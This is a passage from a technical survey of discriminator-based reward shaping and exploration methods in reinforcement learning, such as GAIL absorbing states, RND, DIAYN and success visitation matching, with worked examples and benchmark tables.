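Independent tests in *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) show the bias in a simple task. An agent can move between two states until time runs out, or leave and end the episode. In one version, every step has a true reward of +1, so the expert stays. In the other, every step has a true reward of −1, so the expert leaves at once. Three implementations of the same algorithm, GAIL, learned from an optimal expert's demonstrations. Two matched the expert in the first version and did worse than random in the second. The third succeeded in the second version and failed in the first.

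### Giving the end of the episode a reward of its own

Kostrikov and colleagues propose correcting this by learning what the end of an episode is worth instead of treating it as zero. They add an artificial *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. An extra input to the discriminator indicates whether the agent is in this state. Both the expert's recordings and the policy's episodes include the state, so the discriminator learns a score for it as it does for any other.

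If D is 0.5 everywhere, the reward is −log(1 − D) and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent also receives 0.69 per step in the absorbing state. An agent that finishes after ten steps collects 6.6 before the end and 62.7 afterwards. The total of 69.3 is the same as it would get by never finishing, so it no longer has a reason to stall. If the expert usually finishes and the policy usually doesn't, the absorbing state is more common among the expert examples, so the discriminator scores it higher and finishing brings more reward. On a task where the expert never falls over, the absorbing state gets a low score and falling reduces the agent's future reward.

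With this correction, the agent quickly learned the two robot-arm tasks from the human demonstrations. AIRL needs the same correction because, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, it leaves the absorbing state out of its training data and so can't learn a reward for it. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) and found that the advantage of −log(1 − D) on tasks with variable episode lengths disappeared once they added absorbing states.

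One shortcut is to calculate the value of staying in the absorbing state forever, which is its reward divided by 1 − γ, and add it to the last step. Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable than adding the state to the training data. At γ = 0.99, the division multiplies any error in the learned reward by 100. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) also calculates this value, but uses a bounded reward proportional to (P − Q)/(P + Q), or equivalently to 2D − 1, which limits how large the value of ending can become.

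### Neutral rewards and what they leave open

The log-odds look like a simpler solution because they can be positive or negative and are zero when the classifier can't tell the agent from the expert. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call such rewards *neutral* and argue that they need no absorbing state.

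An idealised discriminator might give a reward of R for each expert action and zero for any other. One step before the goal, an agent can finish and collect R, or alternate forever between a useless action and an expert one. The loop's discounted return is γ/(1 − γ²) times that of finishing, so looping is better whenever γ exceeds about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, its return is about 50 times as large. If the discriminator instead gives −R for non-expert actions, each useless action cancels the reward from the expert one, and looping is never better than finishing.

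Their other objection to the absorbing state concerns tasks that can end in several ways. In Kostrikov and colleagues' scheme, every ending leads to the same absorbing state. If finishing brings a total reward of 60 or 70, the rewards for a good last step and a bad one may differ by only two or three, so the agent can do nearly as well by ending the episode in the wrong way.

Jena and colleagues tested the rewards in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends early only when the agent reaches the goal. In the others, it can also end early in failure, when the agent opens the wrong door (GoToDoor), opens two doors in the wrong order (RedBlueDoors) or touches lava (DistShift). The table shows the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task.

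| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The reward −log(1 − D) clearly failed. The agent had 1,000 expert episodes to learn from and still reached the time limit nearly every time. In the third row, the counterpart of the Hopper result, an agent with no information from the classifier solved Empty every time just by trying to end the episode.

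The ranking of the better methods is less certain. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.97 on GoToDoor is about two episodes. Jena and colleagues also wrote their own version of the absorbing-state method, which learned only from fresh experience, whereas the original reuses old experience. The original already used the log-odds as its reward, so absorbing states and a log-odds reward can be used together.

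The argument for neutral rewards also assumes an idealised discriminator, and real ones are rarely so symmetrical. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the untrained policy, and D may be about 0.1 for everything it does. The log-odds are then −2.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is −21 over ten steps and −220 over an endless episode, so the agent learns to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues describe this effect in AIRL. An unbalanced training set has a similar effect, since twice as many negatives as positives lowers the log-odds of every step by 0.69.

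A policy can still gain reward by looping. Suppose a step forward has D = 0.73 and the step back has D = 0.38, giving log-odds rewards of about 1.0 and −0.5. Going back and forth forever yields a return of about 26, while a final step to the goal with D = 0.95 yields 2.9. A frozen discriminator would keep rewarding the loop. A co-trained discriminator would lower the loop's score as its steps accumulated among the negative examples, though the policy may learn other bad behavior in the meantime.

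## Can a learned signal help before the agent has ever succeeded?

A discriminator trained to distinguish the agent's successes from its failures can't help before the first success, because it has no positive examples. Other discriminators can help earlier because they learn from different comparisons. Some use demonstrations as positive examples, which may lead the agent towards a success but may also leave out states that it needs. Others reward the agent for doing something new, which requires no example of success, but much of what is new is unrelated to the task.

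### No successes, no positives

Suppose the robot arm has run 1,000 episodes without ever landing the object in the bin, so all 1,000 are negatives. In the formula D = P/(P + Q), P is then zero for everything the arm has done. A well-fitted classifier therefore outputs 0 for all of it, whether the arm was closing the gripper on the object or moving its elbow aimlessly.

*Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2022) describes the same problem in two other methods that learn a shaping reward from the agent's own results. SORS ranks past episodes by their total outcome reward and learns a reward that reproduces the ranking, so it has no ranking to learn from if every total is zero. LIRPG adjusts a learned reward to make the policy trained on it collect more outcome reward. If the agent never receives any outcome reward,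 LIRPG has no basis for choosing adjustments.

### Demonstrations as the missing positives

Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, keep the sparse outcome reward and add a term that pulls the policy's visitation distribution towards that of the demonstrations. Their method, POfD, trains a discriminator on the demonstrations as GAIL does. In the notation of the last section, the agent receives

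r − λ log(1 − D)

where r is the outcome reward and λ sets the weight of the imitation term. Without r, this is GAIL's reward, and with λ = 0 it is the plain sparse reward.

Until the first success, r is always zero and the agent learns only by imitation. An arm that roughly follows the demonstrated motion will reach the object far more often than one that moves at random, so it is much more likely to complete the task. Once successes arrive, r rewards the policy for doing better than the demonstrator, which GAIL alone does not. Kang and colleagues call the added term implicit dynamic reward shaping, "dynamic" because the discriminator changes along with the policy. They report state-of-the-art results on a range of sparse-reward benchmarks, even with few and imperfect demonstrations.

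Imperfect demonstrations can still do harm later, because the added term isn't potential-based and can change which policy is best. Suppose the demonstrator takes 60 steps to reach the bin, while a direct route takes 40. At γ = 0.99, success is worth about 0.67 by the direct route and 0.55 by the slow one, a difference of 0.12. But a policy that matches the demonstrations has D = 0.5 and earns 0.69λ at every step, for a discounted total of about 31λ on the slow route. The direct route doesn't occur in the demonstrations, so its steps earn almost nothing from the discriminator. Any λ above about 0.004 therefore gives the slow route the higher return.

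A weight that small may not be enough to guide the arm at the start. The designer can begin with a larger λ and lower it once the arm starts succeeding, but then has to choose how quickly to reduce it.

### When imitation gets stuck

An agent trained by imitation can fail to explore, and so may never reach its first success. Ablett, Chan and Kelly (2023) found this in *Learning from Guided Play*, where a simulated robot arm had to pick up a blue block and stack it on a green one. They trained it with Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the method with the absorbing state from the last section. The arm instead learned to move its empty gripper to the green block and hover there.

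They explain the failure with a small example. Each episode has five steps. The expert reaches the first block, grasps it, lifts it, carries it to the second block and stays there. The agent can also go straight to the second block without the first one, but the true reward includes a large penalty for this. An idealised discriminator gives +1 for any step that the expert took and −1 for any other. The table lists the expert's episode and the agent's first three, with their total rewards.

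| Episode | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's demonstration | 5 | 1 |
| Go straight to the second block and hover | 3 | −1 |
| Reach the first block, drop it, start again, then hover | −1 | −4 |
| Reach and grasp the first block, drop it, start again, then go to the second block | −1 | −5 |

The expert's episode earns the highest learned reward, so the reward's optimum is correct. But the agent hasn't yet had such an episode. It earned 3 in one episode by hovering, and −1 in each of two episodes when it tried to do the task properly. After these three episodes, it estimates the value of going straight to the second block at 0.49 and the value of reaching for the first at 0.13, so it goes back to hovering. The robot at the wall got stuck in the same way, because every failed attempt earned less than staying put.

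The demonstrations contribute to the problem because the expert never drops the block. Every step the agent takes to recover from a drop counts as unlike the expert, even though a learner needs to recover often.

Ablett and colleagues propose to fix this by adding demonstrations of simpler tasks, such as opening the gripper, closing it, reaching for a block and lifting it. Each task has its own discriminator and policy, and a scheduler switches between tasks during an episode. While the arm practises lifting, it gets no reward for hovering over the green block, so it has to interact with the blue one. Because all the policies learn from the same record of experience, the stacking policy learns from those steps too.

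The four tasks were stacking blocks, unstacking and restacking them, bringing a block to a zone, and inserting a block into a slot with less than a millimetre of clearance. Each method had about 6,000 recorded steps of demonstration per task (7,000 for insertion). Discriminator-Actor-Critic did very poorly on all four tasks, worse than behavioural cloning. Guided play reached the expert's level on every task except bringing. When the scheduler chose only the main task, performance on stacking dropped, even though the agent still had the extra demonstrations. This supports the explanation that the arm had been failing to explore.

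Guided play requires someone to choose the simpler tasks and demonstrate each one separately. With enough demonstrations of the main task, behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions, may work better. In the first version of the work, *Learning from Guided Play* (Ablett, Chan and Kelly, 2021), behavioural cloning with 54,000 steps of main-task demonstrations beat guided play on the stacking and bringing tasks. In both versions, Ablett and colleagues generated the demonstrations with policies they had trained by reinforcement learning, so neither version tested how well the method works with a clumsy human demonstrator.

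### A classifier that measures novelty

The alternative is to reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which requires no examples of success. In an environment with only a few states, the agent can count its visits to each and receive a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. Counting doesn't work with camera images because nearly every state occurs only once.

Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine (2017), in *EX2*, use a classifier instead. To score a state x, they train a discriminator with x as the only positive and the agent's earlier states as the negatives. If x is easy to tell apart from everything the agent has seen, it is probably new. Since x makes up the whole positive set, P(x) is 1, and the formula for the best discriminator becomes

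D(x) = 1/(1 + Q(x))

where Q(x) is the share of earlier states that equal x. Solving for Q turns the classifier's output into an estimate of how common the state is. EX2 adds a multiple of −log Q(x) to the task reward. This is the same log-odds reward as in the last section, with a single state as the set of positives.

If the arm's starting pose makes up half of its earlier states, D is 0.67 and the bonus is 0.69 before weighting. For a state that makes up one in a thousand, D is 0.999 and the bonus is 6.9. As the agent keeps returning to the rarer state, that state makes up more of the negative examples and its bonus falls. GAIL rewards the policy for making the discriminator's task harder, whereas EX2 rewards it for making the task easier, which requires the policy to keep finding new states.

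The formula needs adjusting for real sensors. Two readings of the joint angles are never exactly equal, so a powerful enough classifier could distinguish every state from every earlier one, and everything would look new. EX2 adds noise to the network's internal representation so that similar states count as the same. The bonus stops distinguishing between states if there is too much noise, because everything looks familiar, or too little, because everything looks new. Training a separate classifier for each state would be slow, so in one version a single network receives two states and predicts whether they match.

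The hardest test was a first-person maze in the game Doom. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal, had to pass through eight rooms, and received a reward only at the end. It scored a mean of 0.788 with EX2 and 0.250 with the same learning algorithm and no bonus. With VIME, an earlier exploration bonus based on a learned model of the environment, it scored 0.443.

EX2 had less of an advantage on tasks with simpler observations. On the Atari game Frostbite, it scored 4,901, while a method that counts visits to groups of similar states scored 5,214. On Venture, another Atari game, EX2 scored 900 and the counting method scored 445. The classifier's design mattered a great deal in a sparse-reward version of Half-Cheetah, where the single comparison network scored 173.2 and a variant that trained one classifier for each batch of states scored 3.56.

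A novelty classifier can also lose its signal if it compares visited states with generated ones. *Generative Adversarial Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a generator to imitate the states that the agent visits and a discriminator to tell the two apart. When the generator succeeds, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every state and the agent gets no novelty bonus. EX2 avoids this problem because it has no generator.

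### Prediction error instead of a discriminator

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes random network distillation, or RND, which measures novelty without a classifier. A neural network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network trains on the agent's experience to predict those numbers. The second network predicts well for observations like those it has trained on and badly for others, so its error serves as the bonus.

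Earlier methods rewarded the agent for errors in predicting its next observation. This led to the *noisy TV* problem, in which an agent that finds a television showing static can never predict the next frame, so it can stand there and collect the bonus for ever. The output of a fixed random network depends only on the current observation, so the second network can in principle learn to predict it exactly.

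Burda and colleagues trained agents with the same learning algorithm (PPO) on six Atari games with sparse rewards, using either the RND bonus, a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, or no bonus. The table gives the mean final scores.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Gravitar | Solaris | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | 3,906 | 3,282 | −3 |
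| Next-observation error | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 3,371 | 3,246 | 0 |
| No bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 3,426 | 3,387 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 3,351 | 12,327 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Private Eye and little or none on the other games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and opens doors across 24 rooms while avoiding traps. The bonus for errors in predicting the next observation did worse there than no bonus, because the agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent at the boundary couldn't predict which room it would be in next and kept earning the bonus from that randomness, as in the noisy TV problem.

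RND removes randomness only from the prediction target, so a television showing new static at every step would still supply new observations. EX2 has the same weakness. Either method would ignore the static only if its network learned to treat different patterns of static alike.

A novelty bonus helps an agent reach its first success when new states tend to lie on the way to the goal. The most direct evidence comes from agents trained only on the RND bonus, without the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. In the best setting, four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700, which is above the human average. These agents scored while looking for new rooms because exploring the game requires picking up keys and opening doors, which also earn points. In Pitfall!, the agent found no positive reward even with the bonus.

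Those agents also had an advantage because Burda and colleagues counted future bonuses across episodes. If bonuses stop at "game over", an agent that risks a jump towards an unexplored room may lose all future bonuses. When they carry over, an agent that dies loses only the time needed to get back. Burda and colleagues didn't count the game's future score across episodes, because an agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

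RND keeps rewarding novelty after the agent has learned the task. After the agent collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous states stayed rare in the agent's experience, and therefore novel, because they were hard to reach and survive.

RND also struggles with plans whose reward comes much later. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors, although using them earlier would bring an immediate reward. The agent rarely saved them. In 2021, *HAC Explore* noted that RND had not been shown to help agents explore over long distances with continuous actions, such as the motor commands of a robot arm.

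*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) attributes RND's prominence to its simplicity and results, but objects that its reward is hard to interpret. EX2's output estimates how common a state is, whereas RND's is a distance with no fixed scale, and no one can predict how fast it will fall with repeated visits. The published scores don't settle which of the two explores better. RND scored about twice as much as EX2 on Venture, but Burda and colleagues trained RND with a different learning algorithm on nearly two billion frames, while Fu and colleagues trained EX2 for 50 million time steps.

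### Skills that a discriminator can tell apart

An agent can also explore by learning several distinct behaviours before it has a task. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, call these behaviours *skills* and their method DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks a skill number z at random, and the policy receives this number along with the state. A discriminator sees only the state and estimates the probability q(z|s) that the agent is using skill z. The reward is

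log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of picking that skill. With ten equally likely skills, the agent earns 0 if the discriminator can do no better than chance and log 10, or 2.30, if it is certain of the right skill. Both networks benefit when each skill leads to different states, so they cooperate, unlike in GAIL.

Subtracting log p(z) keeps the reward from being negative as long as the discriminator does at least as well as chance, and it doesn't affect which skill is easiest to recognise. Without the subtraction, every reward would be zero or negative, which would create the termination bias described in the last section.

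DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. If two skills lead to neighbouring states, random movements will make them overlap and the discriminator will confuse them, so the skills have to spread out. On simulated robots, DIAYN learned skills that included running forwards and backwards, hopping and doing flips, all without a task reward. Some of the skills solved standard benchmark tasks.

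For a sparse task, a second policy learns to choose among the skills already learned. In one test, a four-legged robot had to visit five waypoints in order and received a reward only on reaching each one. The second policy chose a skill every 100 steps, so it made far fewer decisions than a policy that controls every motor command. It did better than VIME and standard algorithms that did not use skills. Eysenbach and colleagues also found that starting from a DIAYN skill sped up learning on several other tasks, but that comparison did not count the steps spent learning the skills. They argue that this is fair when the task reward is hard to obtain but practice without it is not, or when many tasks share the same skills.

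DIAYN's weakness is that its discriminator can distinguish skills that differ in ways nobody cares about. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states is enough to tell two skills apart. Suppose our robot arm learns ten skills, each of which holds the gripper at a different place in the air. If the places are far enough apart, the discriminator identifies every skill with certainty and the arm earns the maximum reward of 2.30 per step. Touching the object couldn't raise that reward, so the arm has no incentive to do it.

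One remedy is to give the discriminator only the part of the state that matters. If its only input is the object's position, a skill that never moves the object earns no reward on average. Eysenbach and colleagues similarly gave the discriminator only the position of the four-legged robot's centre of mass, which improved performance on the waypoint task. The designer must then know which part matters, but choosing it is much less work than writing a complete reward.

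The approach is still taught. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a DIAYN-style training objective. If the learned skills all behave alike, it advises checking both the discriminator's accuracy and the states the skills visit. Checking the states is essential because the discriminator would identify the ten hovering skills with perfect accuracy.

### Finding the goal and learning from it

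Because novelty alone doesn't solve credit assignment, Devidze and colleagues' method, ExploRS, combines a novelty bonus with a shaping reward learned from the agent's own outcome rewards. The bonus is based on visit counts for groups of similar states and doesn't use a discriminator. The learned reward starts to help once outcome rewards arrive.

They analyse a corridor in which the agent starts with n₁ states on its right, the last of which contains the goal, and n₂ states on its left that lead nowhere. For a simplified learner, they prove that finding the best policy takes n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) steps with the bonus alone and at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 with both the bonus and the learned reward. With 20 states on the right and 40 on the left, that is 1,240 steps compared with at most 62. The gap probably arises because a learner that updates one step at a time carries a reward back by only one state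 per visit, while a learned reward can credit the earlier steps directly. The theorem gives the same lower bound for the learned reward alone as for no shaping, which is expected because the method can't help until the agent has succeeded once.

Devidze and colleagues also tested a task in which a small reward can mislead the agent. The agent moves along a line, has to pick up the right key out of ten, and then goes to the goal for a reward of 1. Reaching the goal without the right key gives 0.01. Three methods that learned a shaping reward from outcomes, including adapted versions of SORS and LIRPG, did worse here than no shaping. The agent finds the small reward first, and the learned reward then encourages it to return for more. ExploRS did better than all the other methods in this task, but the experiments covered only simple environments (a chain of 61 states, a grid of four rooms and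 this line). A first positive is therefore not enough for a method that learns from the agent's successes, because it may be an example of the wrong behaviour if the outcome reward also gives a little for something other than the task.

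## What does a discriminator add once there are successes and failures to compare?

Once an agent has both succeeded and failed at a task, a discriminator can reward the steps that were more common in the successes, so it then mainly helps with credit assignment. These rewards can leave the goal unchanged if each action always has the same result. If chance affects the results, the discriminator may also reward the agent for luck.

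### Imitating the agent's own best episodes

The early versions treat the agent's best past episodes as expert demonstrations. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (Guo, Oh and colleagues, 2018) keeps a buffer of the episodes with the highest returns and runs GAIL with this buffer in place of expert demonstrations. The method, GASIL, adds the discriminator's reward to the task reward, as POfD does with demonstrations. As the agent improves, better episodes replace worse ones in the buffer. Gangwani and Liu (2018) independently developed the same method in *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies*.

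Guo and colleagues added this reward to the learning algorithm PPO on simulated robots. It helped on most tasks when the task reward came at every step, and on all of them, by a large margin, when the simulator delivered the accumulated reward only every 20 steps. Such a reward is delayed but not sparse, so the result is evidence of better credit assignment but little evidence about finding a first success. Buffer size also mattered. On a walking task, the agent did poorly with a buffer of 500 steps, which gave the discriminator too few examples, and with one of 5,000 steps, which let in worse episodes.

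In *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021) present SORS, which trains a classifier to predict which of two whole episodes had the higher task return. A network assigns a reward to each step, and an episode's score R is the discounted sum of these rewards. The predicted probability that the first episode had the higher return is exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). To predict well, the network has to give more reward to steps that occur in better episodes. The learned reward then replaces the task reward. Memarian and colleagues decided against using it as a potential because potential-based shaping only changes the starting values, and the agent can "learn away" its effect.

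They proved that replacing the task reward with the learned reward is harmless in a deterministic environment if both rank all possible episodes in the same order. When outcomes depend on chance, matching the order isn't enough. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, and the learned reward scores them 0, 9 and 10. An agent that can choose between a certain 1 and a coin toss between 0 and 10 should take the coin toss, which is worth 5 on average. Under the learned reward, the certain outcome scores 9 and the coin toss still averages 5, so the agent would do better by choosing the certain outcome.

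On six simulated-robot tasks with the same 20-step delay, SORS learned faster than an agent trained on the delayed reward. On four of the tasks, it did about as well as an agent trained on the simulator's hand-designed dense reward. It did worse than that agent on Half-Cheetah and ended with a better policy on Swimmer.

In *DIRECT*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2023) also use a buffer of the best episodes, but they give the discriminator the return that followed each step as well. The agent's reward is χD + (1 − χ)r, a weighted average of the discriminator's output D and the task reward r. They tested the method in a grid world where the agent must reach a target without touching lava. When all reward came at the end of the episode, all eight DIRECT runs found a near-optimal route within 650,000 steps, using only the discriminator's reward (χ = 1). About half of the PPO runs reached the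 target, and three other algorithms never did. When reward came at every step, PPO needed about 200,000 steps and DIRECT about 350,000, so the discriminator slowed learning in that setting.

### Success visitation matching

GASIL and DIRECT count every step of the current policy as a negative, even if the episode succeeds. Success visitation matching, or SVM, the method of Tsao and colleagues, sorts episodes by their outcome instead. For a state s and action a at a given step of the episode, the reward is

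r_out + λ · clip(log(w⁺/w⁻))

Here r_out is the outcome reward, w⁺ is the share of successful episodes that contained s and a at that step, and w⁻ is the same share for failed episodes. The clip function limits the logarithm to between −β and β, and λ sets the weight. If s and a never occurred in a success, the logarithm counts as minus infinity, so the shaping reward is −λβ, the lowest possible value, even if they never occurred in a failure either.

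In most of the simulated tests, λ was 0.05 and β was 20, so the shaping reward at each step lay between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, the log-odds for the arm holding the object at step 40 are 1.39, so the shaping reward is 0.07. An empty gripper at step 40 occurred only in failures, so its shaping reward is −1.

Without the clipping, the expected shaping reward equals λ times the difference between two distances, added up over the steps: how far the policy's visits are from those of the failures, minus how far they are from those of the successes. Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The agent therefore gains both by behaving like its successes and by behaving unlike its failures.

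In practice, a discriminator estimates the ratio, as described earlier. The full method has these steps:

1. If a pretrained policy is available, it runs some episodes (20 in most of the tests). Successful episodes go into the positives and the others into the negatives.
2. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of steps from the two sets.
3. The policy runs another episode, which joins the positives or the negatives according to its outcome.
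4. The discriminator trains on the enlarged sets, and the policy trains on the outcome reward plus the clipped log-odds. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

AIRL uses the same log-odds reward, but its positives are a fixed set of expert examples and its negatives are all of the agent's episodes, so its signal fades as the agent catches up with the expert. In SVM, the agent's new successes become positives and its old failures remain negatives, so the two sets stay different even when the agent succeeds nearly every time.

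### Why the best policies still succeed

Tsao and colleagues proved that in an environment with deterministic transitions, any policy that maximises the SVM reward also maximises the outcome reward. This holds for any positive λ and β, and for episodes collected by any policy.

The proof uses dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer succeed in the time left. No successful episode can contain a dead end, so a dead end always receives the floor reward of −λβ, as does every later step of the episode. In a deterministic environment, the action that led into the dead end also receives the floor, because it always leads to the same dead end and so can't have occurred in a success. A path that reaches the goal receives at least the floor at every step, plus the outcome reward of 1.

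Suppose the arm has 60 steps left and the floor is −1 per step. If it knocks the object off the table, it earns −60 over the rest of the episode. If it succeeds, it earns at least −59, even by a route it has never tried, and usually much more by a route it knows from earlier successes. This is why the theorem holds even though the shaping reward can add up to many times the outcome reward.

The theorem is weaker than the one for potential-based shaping, which leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Two successful routes can receive different SVM rewards, so a policy can be optimal for the task but not for SVM. This doesn't matter if the only aim is to succeed before time runs out. But a familiar slow route can receive more reward than an unfamiliar fast one, so the agent may lose any incentive to finish quickly.

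The proof also assumes that episodes have a fixed length and that the reward depends on the step number. After a success, the agent moves to a terminal state that occurs only in successful episodes. Once the record contains that state, the agent earns the highest shaping reward there for the rest of the episode. This gives the end of the episode its own value, much like the absorbing state in Discriminator-Actor-Critic. In the experiments, a single discriminator scored all steps without the step number. If holding the object then earned 0.07 at any time, 15 extra steps of holding it would be worth as much as the outcome reward, so an arm whose episode ended at success could gain by delaying. Tsao and colleagues tested a version that included the step number and found no improvement on average, so leaving it out didn't noticeably reduce performance on their tasks.

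### What the floor does to new actions

The SVM reward discourages novelty, since an action the agent has never tried earns the same floor reward as a known dead end. This does little harm in a deterministic task with a known successful route, because that route always succeeds. If chance is involved, the known route might succeed 60% of the time and an untried one 95%. The untried route earns the floor reward at every step until the agent has succeeded with it, so the SVM reward steers the agent away from the better option. Exploration has to come from elsewhere, such as randomness in the policy.

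A neural network also may not give unseen states the lowest reward. In the theorem, an unseen state gets that reward because its count is zero, but a network has no such count and extrapolates to off-support states. With β at 20, it would have to output a probability below about one in 485 million to reach the reward floor. If it instead gives a dead end a probability of 0.9, each step there earns 0.11, and ten such steps add up to more than the outcome reward. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a policy that settles in a dead end to which the classifier happens to assign a high probability.

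### When a success was luck

If the same action can lead to success or failure, a success is weaker evidence that the action was good. Suppose each episode is a single choice between a safe action, which succeeds half the time, and a risky one, which succeeds 10% of the time. The agent has tried the safe action ten times, with five successes, and the risky action once, when it happened to succeed. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, each action's score is its true chance of success plus half the clipped logarithm.

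| Action | Successes and failures so far | Share of all successes | Share of all failures | Clipped logarithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 and 5 | 5/6 | 5/5 | −0.18 | 0.41 |
| Risky | 1 and 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Safe, after nine more risky failures | 5 and 5 | 5/6 | 5/14 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Risky, after nine more failures | 1 and 9 | 1/6 | 9/14 | −1 | −0.40 |

At first, the risky action has the higher score because it has never failed. The agent therefore takes it more often, and retraining the discriminator on the new failures corrects the score. A frozen discriminator would keep favouring the risky action. A lucky first success isn't rare when there are many actions. If the agent tries ten actions like the risky one once each, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

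The example gives a shaping reward only for the decision. The formal version of SVM also gives one for the state that follows, 0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure. The risky action's initial score then falls to 0.20 while the safe action's stays at 0.41, so the agent chooses correctly. This reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, because an action with a 30% chance of success that succeeded on its only try would still score 0.60.

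One remedy is to track how much evidence there is for each state. *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method, SASR, that represents a state's chance of success by a Beta distribution, which narrows as data accumulate. If the distribution starts out uniform, one success in one try gives an estimate of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.24. Nine failures after that lower the estimate to 0.17 and the standard deviation to 0.10.

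With enough data, the ranking of actions in a one-decision task is always right, because the logarithm rises with an action's success rate. In longer episodes, the SVM reward can prefer the wrong action even with unlimited data. Suppose the arm can either grasp an object or scoop it up, and then has to carry it for ten steps. A grasp fails at once 40% of the time, and the arm always succeeds the other 60%. A scooped object stays in place until the last step, when it falls off 30% of the time, so scooping is the better action, with a 70% success rate.

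Now suppose the arm tries grasping and scooping equally often, with λ = 0.05 and β = 20. A firmly held object occurs only in successes, so each step of carrying it earns 1. Each step after a failed grasp earns −1, and the average for grasping is 0.2 per step. A scooped object occurs in both successes and failures, so carrying it earns only about 0.01 per step. The rewards total 2.8 for grasping and 1.2 for scooping. Grasping still scores higher if the network's probabilities only reach about 0.07 and 0.93, so the error doesn't depend on extreme outputs.

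In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) identifies the underlying problem, which is that the states visited in successful episodes reflect "lucky draws" from the environment as well as good actions, and no policy can reproduce the luck. Deterministic environments have no such luck. Russo studies a simpler method, *success conditioning*, in which the agent copies the actions from its successes but gets no reward for reaching the same states. In the carrying example, 54% of the successes began with a scoop, so the agent would scoop 54% of the time instead of 50%, a small improvement.

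Russo proved that this update can't lower the success rate if the agent knows the frequencies exactly, but it may hardly change the policy. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the agent starts by choosing them equally often, one update raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated exact updates converge to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes, even with random transitions. In Russo's example, the agent would choose the better action 99% of the time after about 230 updates.

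These guarantees don't cover small samples. In the one-decision example, the agent took the risky action in only one of 11 tries, but that try succeeded and was one of its six successes. Copying the successes would raise the risky action's probability from 9% to 17% and lower the true success rate from 46% to 43%. Similarly, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that existing methods that label each episode with the outcome it achieved and then imitate it don't necessarily improve the policy, but that a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

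Guo and colleagues wrote in 2018 that most self-imitation methods need a deterministic environment to guarantee improvement. They also found that GASIL's advantage over PPO grew when they added noise to the robot's observations. But the noise made the sensors less reliable without changing whether the same movement would succeed from one try to the next, so the experiment doesn't directly test the problem with luck.

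### How much SVM speeds up learning

Most of the SVM experiments improve a robot policy that already succeeds some of the time. The largest set uses 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 1% to 55% of attempts, depending on the task. At a 1% success rate, the 20 initial episodes have only about an 18% chance of including a success, so on the hardest tasks the discriminator may have started without any positive examples.

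Tsao and colleagues improved the policy in two ways. DSRL leaves the pretrained network unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it. Residual reinforcement learning adds a small learned correction to each action. With both methods, SVM brought the average success rate in each of the three kitchens above 80%. Compared with training on the outcome reward alone, SVM with DSRL learned much faster and reached a clearly higher success rate. SVM with residual learning either needed at most half as many steps or reached a significantly higher success rate.

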